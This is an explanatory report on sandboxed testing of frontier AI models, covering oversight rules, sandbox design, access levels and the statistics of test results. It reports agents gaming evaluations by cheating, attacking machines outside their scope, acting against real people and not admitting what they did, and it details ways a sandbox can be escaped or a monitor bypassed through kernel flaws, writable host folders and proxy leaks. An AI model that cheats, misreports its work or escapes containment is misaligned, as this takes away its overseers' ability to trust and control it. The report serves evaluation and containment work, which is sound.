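# Sandboxed testing of frontier AI models and the risk of development under weak oversight

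## What sandboxed testing is and what counts as weak oversight

In sandboxed testing, a tester gives an AI system a task inside a computing environment built to keep its actions away from real machines and data, then records what happens. The purpose is to learn what the system can do and what it tends to do. AI companies and government institutes test the most capable models this way, largely to look for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks.

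Such a test protects people only if someone runs it safely and someone with the power to act learns of a bad result. In much of the world, the developer still decides whether to test, how to do it safely, and whom to tell about the results. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law.

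### Models, agents and tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, so which models qualify changes over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it came out in March 2023, but it is now far behind the frontier. Nobody knows a new model's abilities before testing it, so evaluators need a rougher way to choose which models to test. One option is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, used compute as a guide at first. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an essay from the institute's first year, also notes that this approach could miss a risky system.

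A model by itself only produces output, usually text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a command line or a browser, and lets it act over many steps without a human choosing each one. Anthropic's Claude Code is an agent that writes software. Given a bug report, it can open the relevant files, change the code, run the program, read any error messages and try again.

An evaluation is a structured test of a model's capability (what it can do) or its propensity (what it tends to do when it has several options). To measure capability, AISI makes heavy use of "capture the flag" tasks, in which an agent has to find a piece of text (the flag) hidden in a target computer system. Suppose the agent comes across an administrator's password that its instructions forbid it to use. Testing whether it could get in with the password measures capability, while testing whether it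 tries to measures propensity. A good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the other, because a model may be able to do great damage but reliably refrain, or may try things it is not yet competent to carry out.

A model can't damage anything in a test that consists of questions and written answers, but an agent's commands run on an actual computer and could do damage. Testers therefore use a sandbox. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes one widely used arrangement. The model runs in one place, and the testing software, Inspect, passes the model's commands to a separate, isolated environment, where they run. For a test of hacking skill, that environment might hold a small network of simulated computers that exists only during the test.

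AISI classifies sandbox isolation along three dimensions: which tools the model may use, how hard it is to break out of the sandbox into the host machine, and what the sandbox can reach over a network, including the internet. A sandbox can be strict on one dimension and loose on another. When AISI released the toolkit, it was mainly worried that an agent would accidentally damage infrastructure, but it was already testing agents' ability to escape the sandbox.

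Safeguards are the training and filters meant to make a released model refuse or block dangerous requests, such as one for the steps to make a nerve agent. Evaluators often test with the safeguards off, or try to break them, because refusals hide what the model can do and a determined criminal may find a way around them. The system in the sandbox may therefore be more dangerous than the one the public will use.

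Internal use is a developer's own use of a model it has not released to the public, such as when a company's engineers let the model write and run code on the company's servers. Rules that take effect at public release come too late to cover this use. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or "weights", anyone can download, run and modify. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, put the weights of its R1 model online in January 2025. Anyone who downloaded them can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. DeepSeek cannot recall the copies, so rules that rely on withdrawing a faulty product do not work for open weights.

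### Who runs the tests

Developers do much of the testing themselves. They get the model first, can switch off its safeguards and know how they trained it, but they also have a product to sell. Some hire contractors to build test environments or attack the model. This brings in outside skill, but the developer still chooses the questions and pays for the work. Specialist research organisations, such as the American non-profit METR and the London-based Apollo Research, also test models, as do government institutes, chiefly AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

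AISI argues for outside testers partly because companies have conflicts of interest, whereas an independent body can check a company's claims and decide for itself which risks to examine. A state body can also draw on national security expertise that a private firm lacks. Independent testing still has limits. AISI helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research adopt its sandboxing tools, which saves each of them from having to build its own and should make results easier to compare, but a weakness in the shared tools could affect all of them. AISI also thought, in that first year, that the science was too young for an independent test to certify a model as safe.

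### The other kind of sandbox

"Sandbox" also has a legal meaning, and confusing it with the technical one leads to bad conclusions about who is testing what. A regulatory sandbox is a legal scheme that lets a firm try out a product under a regulator's supervision, often with relaxed enforcement. Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025) recounts that financial regulators took the word from programmers' enclosed test environments, and that the UK Financial Conduct Authority introduced the first formal scheme in 2015. The regulators kept the idea of a safe place to experiment but not the isolation, so a trial may well take place in the real world, which a technical sandbox is meant to prevent.

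Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027. The EU pushed this deadline back by a year in an amending law of July 2026. Firms enter by choice, as Marcelin (2026) points out in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, and as of August 2025 only Spain had a sandbox running.

A firm that enters a sandbox agrees a plan with the national authority, then develops and tests its system under supervision for a limited time before putting it on the market. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the firm can use as evidence that it complies with the Act. Paragraph 12 of Article 57, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57 AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, leaves participants liable for any damage to third parties but spares them administrative fines under the Act if they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance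 in good faith. FARI, an AI institute in Brussels, notes that the Act does not explicitly allow exemptions from its requirements, so the relief is from penalties. Utah's AI office can go further by granting up to two years of "regulatory mitigation", which may include exemption from state rules, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*.

The cases these schemes handle are very different from hacking tests. In 2024, the French data protection authority used its regulatory sandbox to examine a text-generating tool for jobseekers from France Travail, the public employment agency. It recommended, among other things, standard prompts telling users to enter as little personal data as possible. That is worthwhile, but it doesn't test whether an agent can break out of a virtual machine.

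By January 2025 the Datasphere Initiative had counted 31 national sandboxes aimed at AI innovation, some still in development. A government could run any of these without ever testing a frontier model. Singapore's "Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox" is harder to classify because developers and outside testers use it to work out common evaluations under a regulator's oversight. Even so, "sandbox" in its name refers to this collaboration and does not imply that the system being tested is isolated.

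### Five questions about oversight

Oversight of frontier models is weak, for the purpose of comparing countries, if the answer to at least one of these questions is no:

1. Is there a duty to test? A law obliges the developer to evaluate the model by some defined point, such as public release or first internal use.
2. Is there an independent tester? Somebody evaluates the model who neither built it nor answers to the company that did.
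3. Does that tester have access? It can demand the model itself, early enough and with the safeguards off where necessary, and does not have to wait for an invitation.
4. Is there a duty to report incidents? The developer must tell an authority when a model fails or someone misuses it in a potentially harmful way, during development as well as after release.
5. Is there power to enforce? An authority can inspect, impose fines or halt a release.

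The EU's AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, illustrates the fifth. It can now carry out on-site inspections and impose fines and periodic penalty payments on providers within its remit, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

The questions are separate because a country can pass on some and fail on others. One country's law might require every developer to test and to report incidents, with heavy fines for failing to do either, but let developers run and grade their own tests. That country passes on the first, fourth and fifth questions and fails on the two about an outside tester. Another country might have an excellent state institute but no law giving it authority over companies. The institute can then examine a model only if the company agrees, and the company can refuse without penalty. AISI's early tests of unreleased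 models likewise depended on working with the companies. Oversight is weak in both countries, but fixing it would take an outside tester in the first and a law in the second.

"Weak" therefore describes a set of rules, not a type of country. A wealthy democracy with strict consumer law could fail on four of the five, and an authoritarian state could pass on four. The answers can also differ by stage of work within one country, which may impose firm duties at public release and none during internal use.

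This standard is deliberately crude. A single "no" counts as weak oversight, so the label covers both governments that work hard at the problem and governments that ignore it. Knowing which answer was "no" is more useful than knowing that the label applies. Five "yes" answers also don't make a model safe, because a developer can meet a duty to test with an easy test. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed even if everyone followed the rules.

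### One model, four states

The questions get harder when the work crosses borders. In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model in state A and hires a contractor in state B to test it under a confidential contract. The contractor runs the model in a sandbox with the safeguards off and finds that, in four out of ten runs, the model can take over a simulated hospital network without help. The company adds safeguards, judges them good enough and releases the model in state C. A criminal then gets past the model's refusals and uses it to shut down a real hospital in state D.

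State A was best placed to require a test, because the company, its staff and the machines holding the model were all within reach of its courts. It could have required one at any stage, including before internal use. State C could have made a test a condition of entering its market, even though the company is foreign. The EU claims this kind of reach. The wording in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the Act to anyone placing a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever that provider is established. But a company can avoid such a condition by staying out of the market. State B could have regulated how its contractor ran the test, with rules on isolation for example, but it had no control over whether the company commissioned one. State D could not have required anything unless the company was also offering the model there.

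Only the company and the contractor saw the result. A duty to report incidents probably would not have brought it to light, because the test went to plan, nothing failed and nobody misused anything. To learn of the four runs, A or C would have needed either a rule requiring test results to be sent to an authority or an independent tester with access to repeat the work. D would have depended on one of the other three passing on a warning, which a confidentiality clause or a secrecy law might have prevented.

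A could have forbidden the release altogether if its law gave some authority that power. C could have kept the model off its own market, which might have protected the hospital in D, but only if the criminal had no other way to get the model. If the company had published the weights, a ban in C would have had little effect once copies were circulating. B could have shut down the contractor, but the company could then have hired another in a state with fewer rules, a move known as regulatory arbitrage. D could act only afterwards, by prosecuting the criminal or hearing a claim against the company. A place in C's regulatory sandbox would not have shielded the company from that claim, because the Future of Privacy Forum notes that such schemes protect a firm only within their own jurisdiction.

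If the model never reaches the public, but during a test the agent escapes the contractor's sandbox in B and damages a computer in D, then C is no longer involved, and rules that cover only models placed on the market don't apply. That leaves whatever A requires of a developer before release and whatever B requires of a firm that runs dangerous software for a client. This scenario is now plausible, since tests affected outsiders' systems in 2026.

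## How a sandboxed test is set up and run

The choices a tester makes before giving a model its first instruction mostly determine whether the agent could reach a stranger's computer during the test. In a hypothetical but typical case, an evaluator wants to know whether a new model, working alone, could break into a small company's network and steal a file of customer records. The evaluator plans to use Inspect, the testing software that AISI released as open source in April 2024.

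### From a threat to a task

"Criminals will use this model to rob small businesses" is too vague to test, so the evaluator has to replace it with something a computer can check. A capture-the-flag task suits this threat reasonably well. The evaluator builds a small imitation of a company's network, hides a flag in the customer file and tells the agent to retrieve it. This leaves out part of the threat. For instance, the simulated company has no staff who might notice an intruder unless someone simulates them too.

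Some tasks test a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a web page. Others use a "cyber range", a simulated network in which the agent must carry out a sequence of steps. Early in 2026, AISI tested seven models on two ranges it had built. Evaluators can also choose from the more than 200 ready-made evaluations that AISI lists for Inspect. Using these saves work and makes models easier to compare, but they may be a poor match for the threat being tested.

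Inspect divides a test into "samples". Each sample contains the agent's instructions and the correct answer, and can also include files and a set-up script. For the stolen-file test, a sample could specify two machines, one where the agent starts and one named "victim". Inspect would copy the flag onto "victim" before the test begins. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, the manual for this part of the software, each sample gets its own sandbox so that one attempt can't interfere with another.

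### The loop, and where the model is

Once the evaluator starts the test, the software repeats a short cycle:

1. Inspect sends the model its instructions and a list of the tools it may call. One tool might run shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer.
2. The model replies. Its reply may contain a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a directory.
3. Inspect passes the command into the sandbox, and the simulated machine executes it.
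4. Inspect collects the output, adds it to the conversation and sends everything back to the model for its next reply.

The cycle ends when the agent submits an answer or uses up its computation budget. AISI found in 2026 that raising this budget changes how capable a model appears.

The model usually stays outside the sandbox. A closed model runs on its developer's or a cloud company's servers, and Inspect connects to it over the internet.

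This improves security because an agent that broke out would land on the evaluator's machine, which doesn't hold the model's weights. METR, which runs Inspect evaluations on a platform called Hawk, takes the separation further. *Sandbox Network Isolation*, part of METR's manual for Hawk, describes a setup in which a trusted program called the runner makes every call to the model, and the untrusted sandbox holds no key to the model. An agent that found such a key could start new conversations with the model that wouldn't appear in the evaluator's log.

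The separation also leaves a gap that a careless tester could miss, because the sandbox's rules cover only the commands that run inside it. AISI warns that Inspect's web search tool still works when the evaluator cuts the sandbox off from the network, because the tool runs outside it. Some model providers also offer search or code execution on their own servers, and METR's *Isolation Levels* advises testers to treat turning on either one as granting network access.

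Whatever the sandbox prints goes back to Inspect, which has to process it. When UK AISI released its sandboxing toolkit in August 2025, it was already considering how to stop a future agent from using this output to attack Inspect's own code.

### Logging, scoring and clearing up

Inspect records the conversation and the tool calls in a log, which people can follow in a viewer while the test runs. A separate trace log shows when each sandbox command began and ended, which helps engineers find commands that hung or failed. Thorough logging can slow programs down. On some of Hawk's virtual machines, every program has to wait until the system has recorded its start. METR measured one loop of commands at about 35 program starts a second with this wait and about 410 without it.

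A few lines of code can score the stolen-file test by checking whether the agent's answer contains the flag. When no single string proves success, the scoring program can run its own commands in the sandbox, for example to check whether a file has changed. To keep the agent from seeing reference solutions and hidden tests, METR recommends putting them in a container with no network connection, which the trusted runner can still reach by another route.

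The software also has to distinguish an agent's failures from faults in the test. When a command fails because the agent lacks permission, Inspect can report this to the model, which may try something else. When the connection to the sandbox fails unexpectedly, Inspect marks the sample as an error rather than counting it as the model's failure. However, if a command produces more than 10 megabytes of output, Inspect's built-in sandboxes drop the beginning and still report success, so AISI warns developers not to rely on an error message.

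A score does not show how the agent got the flag. An agent that stumbled on a copy the evaluator had left behind would score the same as one that broke into the server. Evaluators therefore read the transcripts to look for cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The transcripts can be very long, so several groups have built software to help. Docent, from the research group Transluce, summarises transcripts, groups similar ones and searches them. Transect, which AISI released in October 2026, helps a reader decide which parts of an agent's work to investigate and then check the resulting interpretation against the transcript, since a neat summary of a long transcript can be wrong.

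At the end of a run, Inspect deletes the containers and networks it created. An interrupted run may leave some behind, and the evaluator then has to delete them with a separate command. Some evaluators keep the containers for a while to examine the state the agent left them in.

The evaluator's access to the model should end too. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists access that continues past its authorised period as a separate security risk. Someone who later steals the login could use a model that the developer thinks no outsider can reach.

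### Three layers of isolation

The choice of tools is the simplest dimension of isolation in UK AISI's classification. An agent with no tool for running code can't use code to attack anything. But a hacking test needs such a tool, so for the stolen-file test the evaluator has to rely on the other two layers, which separate the sandbox from the host machine and from the network.

#### Separation from the host

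Most sandboxes are either containers or virtual machines, which differ in whether they have their own kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel controls which programs may use the memory, the disk and everything else, so anyone who controls it controls the machine. A container is a group of programs, with its own files, that the kernel keeps apart from the rest. Containers start quickly and many fit on one computer, but they share the host's kernel, as Docker's *Isolation layers* explains. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor keeps it apart from the host.

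If the agent finds a serious flaw in the kernel, it may be able to use it from inside a container to take over the host and every other sandbox running there. Inside a virtual machine, the same flaw gives the agent control of a simulated computer that the evaluator had already handed over to it, and it still has to get past the hypervisor. gVisor, a middle option, runs a substitute kernel as an ordinary program on the host, so an attack written for the real kernel hits the substitute.

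In work published in March 2026, AISI found that common container set-ups do not reliably hold frontier models if the set-ups have a weakness. Testers can deny the agent administrator rights inside the container, but AISI warns that a capable model may obtain them anyway. Shared folders can also undo the separation between the container and the host, because an agent that can write to a host folder might alter the configuration file for the next test and give later agents more privileges. Inspect therefore blocks writable host folders unless the tester explicitly overrides the block.

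UK AISI built its toolkit around this range of risks. It supports Docker Compose for simple sets of containers, Kubernetes for larger, more complicated ones, and Proxmox, which runs virtual machines, for high-risk tests. A senior person responsible for the risk and a technical lead choose the sandbox together, case by case. It should be stronger when the model is more capable or the stakes are higher.

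Using the strongest option every time would be simpler, but it would restrict which tasks can run. None of the hardened set-ups on Hawk can use a graphics processor, which many machine-learning tasks need. If the tester makes an exception, that part of the sandbox runs as an ordinary container, and METR suggests compensating with measures such as closer monitoring or a dedicated machine. Most of Hawk's virtual machines also cannot run older 32-bit programs, which could rule out a hacking task built around the kind of old software a neglected company server might have.

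METR tells testers to use its "strict" isolation level for any evaluation that can run under it. If a test's author doesn't specify a level, the test runs at the looser "standard" level, usually in an ordinary container, unless the platform's operator has changed the default. This seems backwards for dangerous tests, because a tester who forgets the setting gets the weaker protection.

#### Network access

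The stolen-file test needs a connection between the agent's machine and the victim machine, but it may not need internet access. Docker can put both machines on an internal network, where they can reach each other and nothing else.

If the tester supplies no network configuration, Inspect writes one that turns the network off. A custom file replaces Inspect's version entirely, and Docker's own default allows outbound internet access. A tester who adds a second machine and leaves out one line may put the agent online by accident. Hawk avoids this by starting every sandbox without internet access unless someone requests it. METR also blocks sandboxes from reaching the surrounding cloud infrastructure and one another's samples, whatever the individual test requests.

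A tester can allow the agent to reach a short list of named sites, rather than blocking the internet or opening all of it. At Hawk's strict level, requests to those sites usually pass through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that inspects each one. By default, the proxy lets the agent fetch pages and copy code from GitHub, but not upload files or send code to GitHub. METR acknowledges that the proxy can't stop every leak, because the address of a page the agent requests can carry information out.

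Even a well-configured sandbox limits only which machines an agent can reach, so the agent may still do something the evaluator didn't want on a machine it is allowed to use. For high-risk runs, METR recommends having a person review tool calls as they happen, with the power to end the run.

### Safeguards off, and sometimes the internet on

If the model refused to attack the simulated company, the evaluator would learn almost nothing about whether it could have broken in, so the developer has to remove the safeguards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. The developer can provide a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. It can also disable the classifiers, which are separate filters that scan the model's inputs and outputs. The evaluator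 then tests roughly what a criminal would have after defeating the safeguards, or what a thief would have after stealing the weights and retraining the model.

That realism is limited, because a result with the safeguards off is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with the released product. To test that, the evaluator needs a second test with the safeguards on and somebody trying to break them. The difference between the two results gives an idea of how effective the safeguards are.

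The case for internet access is similar, since real intruders look things up and download tools. If the agent gives up because its machine lacks a common piece of software, the result reflects the machine as much as the model. UK AISI complained that some existing sandboxes could run code securely but cut the agent off from the internet or files, and that it is hard to predict which tools an agent will need in a long task.

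But an agent with a hacking assignment and an open internet connection can reach real targets. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. METR requires that agents in cyber tests have no access to the public internet unless the agreed scope of the test explicitly includes it. Evaluators can often get much of the benefit of internet access without the risk by installing the likely tools in advance or allowing only the sites that supply software packages, though neither measure helps if the agent needs a tool that nobody anticipated.

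Containment can also distort the test results. An intruder commonly begins with a port scan, which checks which services a machine offers to the network. In one of Hawk's tightest configurations, the software between the sandbox and the outside network accepts every connection before checking whether anything is there to answer, so a scan of outside machines shows every port as open. Running the stolen-file test in that configuration could make a competent agent look incompetent. METR runs tasks that need real scanning in a different kind of sandbox.

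An agent can work out where it is even inside a sealed network. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the initial countermeasures, and without needing to escape, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. This weakens any claim that an agent under test believed it was attacking a real company.

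### What the developer lets an outside evaluator see

All this assumes that the evaluator could get a version of the model without safeguards. The developer of a closed model controls that, and may offer much less. Charnock and colleagues sort model access into black-box (the evaluator sees only what goes in and comes out), grey-box (some of the internals) and white-box (all of them). They treat information about the model separately. The main options look like this:

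| What the evaluator gets | What it helps to find | Main security cost |
|---|---|---|
| The public product only | Dangers that show through the safeguards, and only after release | Very small |
| Private access before release, including a version without safeguards | Dangerous abilities before the public gets them, and how much the filters block | Someone could misuse or steal access to an unguarded model |
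| Some internals, and permission to train the model further | More precise estimates, and abilities that a little training brings out | Clues to the model's design, and leaked methods for getting past safeguards |
| All internals | Hidden behaviour that questions alone miss, including deliberate underperformance | Someone could reconstruct or steal part or all of the model |
| Training data and the developer's own test results | Which dangerous subjects the model may have learned, and gaps in the developer's tests | Trade secrets reach competitors, or useful hints reach attackers |

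Before release, evaluators also benefit from seeing the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This can help them tell whether the model failed at a task or declined to do it. Seeing the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, helps for the same reason, because those instructions may make the model refuse a task regardless of its ability.

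Grey-box access lets evaluators test a model more deeply and with fewer attempts. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, but evaluators normally see only the piece it outputs. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of producing a particular dangerous command. An evaluator who sees only the output needs about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once, since 0.98^149 is just under 0.05. With access to the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the 2% directly. This helps less with a long hacking task, because success depends on hundreds of choices and on the sandbox's responses.

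White-box access lets evaluators examine and alter the numbers inside the model as it works. It might reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Black-box testing is bad at finding backdoors because nobody can try every possible input. Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access can't simply replace another, so full details of the training data don't make up for a lack of white-box access. But the evidence for white-box testing comes from models whose weights are public. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed model.

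To assess the danger of granting more access, Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and tried to match each kind of access to the threats it creates. Their clearest example of a bad outcome is Meta's LLaMA. Meta gave the model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody soon published all of it, including the weights, on a file-sharing network. That case illustrates the risk of handing over the files, but not the risk of letting evaluators inspect internals through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, which is what Charnock and colleagues favour.

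An interface doesn't fully protect a model. Researchers have extracted part of a commercial model by studying the probabilities it returned. Even plain question-and-answer access carries some risk, because a competitor can collect many answers and train an imitation on them. OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek may have done this to its models. Hurel and colleagues concede that some of the threats they list are still hypothetical, and many of their examples did not involve evaluators. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported their project.

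The two papers both use the labels AL1 to AL3 for rising levels of access, but define them somewhat differently. Charnock and colleagues include the system prompt and the chain of thought in AL1, while Hurel and colleagues put the system prompt and the raw chain of thought in AL2. A company could therefore announce that it gives evaluators AL1 access and leave readers unsure whether the evaluators could see the model's reasoning. Listing what the evaluators received would be more informative.

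Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is already feasible for frontier companies, and there are precedents for parts of it. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes details of how their safeguards work, including documented weaknesses and their classifiers' scores. Companies have also let outsiders train some models further or see the probabilities. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information, so private arrangements may allow more access than they could identify.

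Evaluators may lack time more than anything else. With three weeks or less, they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat the ones that failed. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A team could get some results from the stolen-file test in that time if it was ready to run, but probably not if they still had to build the company's network. Over a longer period, the developer may keep changing the model while the evaluators work, so the version they test may not be the one that goes on sale.

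## What a test result shows and what it misses

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model from Anthropic, on "Cooling Tower", a cyber range that imitates an industrial control system. The agent got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range and did not finish, so the result was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment, the skill that mattered most. AISI warned against concluding from the failure that the model lacked this ability.

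### Why a success counts for more than a failure

A genuine success shows that the model can do the task with the tools and help it had. But a model can fail a task it is able to do if the instructions are unclear, the machine lacks a tool, or the agent runs out of time.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains this in terms of probability. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether any way of prompting a model can make it produce a particular dangerous output. If the evaluator's procedure raises a false alarm 1% of the time, a reproduced success is about 100 times as likely from a model that can produce the output as from one that can't. If even a capable model rarely produces it, a failure is almost equally likely from either, so it should hardly change the evaluator's mind.

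*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats test results as estimates of a lower bound on how dangerous a model is. The evaluator takes the most dangerous thing the model did in testing and concludes that the model is at least that dangerous.

### What a run of failures is worth

Failures do add up to something if there are enough of them. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of p on each run of the stolen-file test, and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails all n runs is (1 − p)^n. The evaluator looks for the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

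(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true success rate were higher than p, the agent would succeed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. The evaluator can therefore treat p as an upper bound on the success rate, at 95% confidence. When n is about 30 or more, p is nearly equal to 3/n.

| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
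| 29 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the same formula and gives the figures for 29, 299 and 2,995 runs. Zero break-ins in five runs is compatible with an agent that breaks in on almost half of its attempts.

Even a 3% success rate is a concern, because it applies to each run and a criminal can keep trying. A hundred failures in the sandbox don't rule out a true rate of 3%, the upper bound, and at that rate a criminal who also ran the agent a hundred times would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

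How much repeated attempts help an attacker is harder to judge when the attack has several stages. Complete successes may be too rare to count, so some evaluators divide a task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared position at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work through a case with four milestones and ten failed tries at each. They calculate how many tries at individual milestones an attacker could make while the evaluator can still say, with 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. The limit is at least 169 tries if every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, but 10 if the attacker keeps all progress. Real intruders often keep some progress, since a stolen password usually still works after the next step fails.

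All these figures depend on the runs being independent, but in practice the runs share much of their setup. Repeating a test reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct a fault that affects every run. AISI once misconfigured a hacking test so that nobody could have solved it. A hundred runs of that test would have produced a hundred failures and a bound of 3%, which would not have measured the model's ability. A subtler fault, such as a broken tool that hampers every run, has much the same effect.

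Weak prompting is a shared mistake of this kind. The formula bounds how often the model succeeds with this evaluator's instructions and tools, but a more skilful user might do better with the same model. Kaur argues that improving the method of asking can be far more informative than adding runs. In an invented example, one method draws out the harm 90% of the time from a dangerous model and 10% of the time from an acceptable one. If that method fails once to draw out the harm, the result is as informative as about 4,400 clean answers on an ordinary benchmark where the dangerous model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts and the acceptable one once in two thousand. Nobody has shown that a method this good exists for the worst dangers, but the example explains why evaluators spend so long on prompts and tools.

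### Larger budgets

The formula is also unreliable when the budget is too small, and there are good measurements of this effect. An agent uses computation as it reads and writes tokens, the short chunks of text that language models work with, so evaluators commonly cap the tokens in a run. If a task needs 30 million tokens and the cap is 10 million, the agent will fail every time.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the testing company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only with budgets above 10 million tokens. AISI had raised its cap to 50 million tokens per run. Success rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain of that size took twice as many extra tokens as the one before. Runs at the 50-million cap cost around $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At the average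 price, a hundred runs of one task would cost about $1,000. A government can easily afford that, but the total rises quickly with dozens of tasks and several models. AISI also said that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to give precise success rates.

A longer study from the institute extended the work beyond hacking. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The main experiment gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, the same software and the same enlarged budgets on five benchmarks. Each model made five runs at each task without being told whether its answers were right, and five more in which it learned after each answer whether it was correct. The average gains over the budgets that other evaluators typically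 use were very uneven:

| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Enlarged budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
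| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The small gains on the two programming benchmarks also need careful interpretation, because evaluators already give agents large budgets there. When AISI used 1 million tokens as the starting point instead, increasing the budget to 10 million raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but a far larger one still made almost no difference.

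The two remaining benchmarks were hacking tests, for which McFadyen and colleagues reused earlier AISI data. All ten models that had attempted a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds on what they could achieve with more tokens.

An agent in this study could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and one correct answer was enough. This generous scoring suits hacking better than medicine, because an intruder can usually tell whether an attempt has worked, while a patient who receives several different answers may have no idea which one to believe.

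In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* converted the hacking results into time horizons. A model's time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it has an 80% chance of completing. The strongest models had an estimated time horizon of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. No model finished "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for it.

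The cap also made the models seem to improve more slowly. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI says this is because a cap cuts off the longest tasks first and newer models make better use of extra tokens. A government that kept testing with the token budget it chose in 2024 would underestimate each new model by more than the last. It is less clear how far this pattern holds outside hacking and programming, and HealthBench gives reason to doubt that it holds everywhere.

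### Cheating

A test can overstate what a model can do if the agent cheats. On 21 July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked for cheating had tried to cheat. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule, and the agent uses it as a shortcut to the goal that the task should not allow. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. Agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target and probed the testing software for leaks. In one misconfigured test that nobody could have solved, the agent ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage.

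Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports that AISI's analysis covered 475 runs for each of five models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which would be about 67 of its runs. The true rates may be higher because another AI model checked for cheating and may have missed cases. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with a model's capability, and AISI suspects that how a developer trains a model matters more.

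Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result. The institute says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published figures, but that assurance depends on how well staff spot cheating in the transcripts.

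These are rates of attempted cheating. Successful cheating matters more for a score but seems to be rarer. In late 2025 Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, searched the American centre's old test logs for solutions that agents had reached by cheating. They found such solutions in between 0.1% and 0.3% of logs on two public benchmarks, depending on the type of cheating, and in 4.8% on an internal one, where agents had crashed the target server without exploiting the intended flaw. These figures, too, are lower bounds. Cheating in a few percent of logs would barely change an average score, but it could matter a great deal if it occurred on the hardest tasks, where one success may decide whether a model counts as dangerous.

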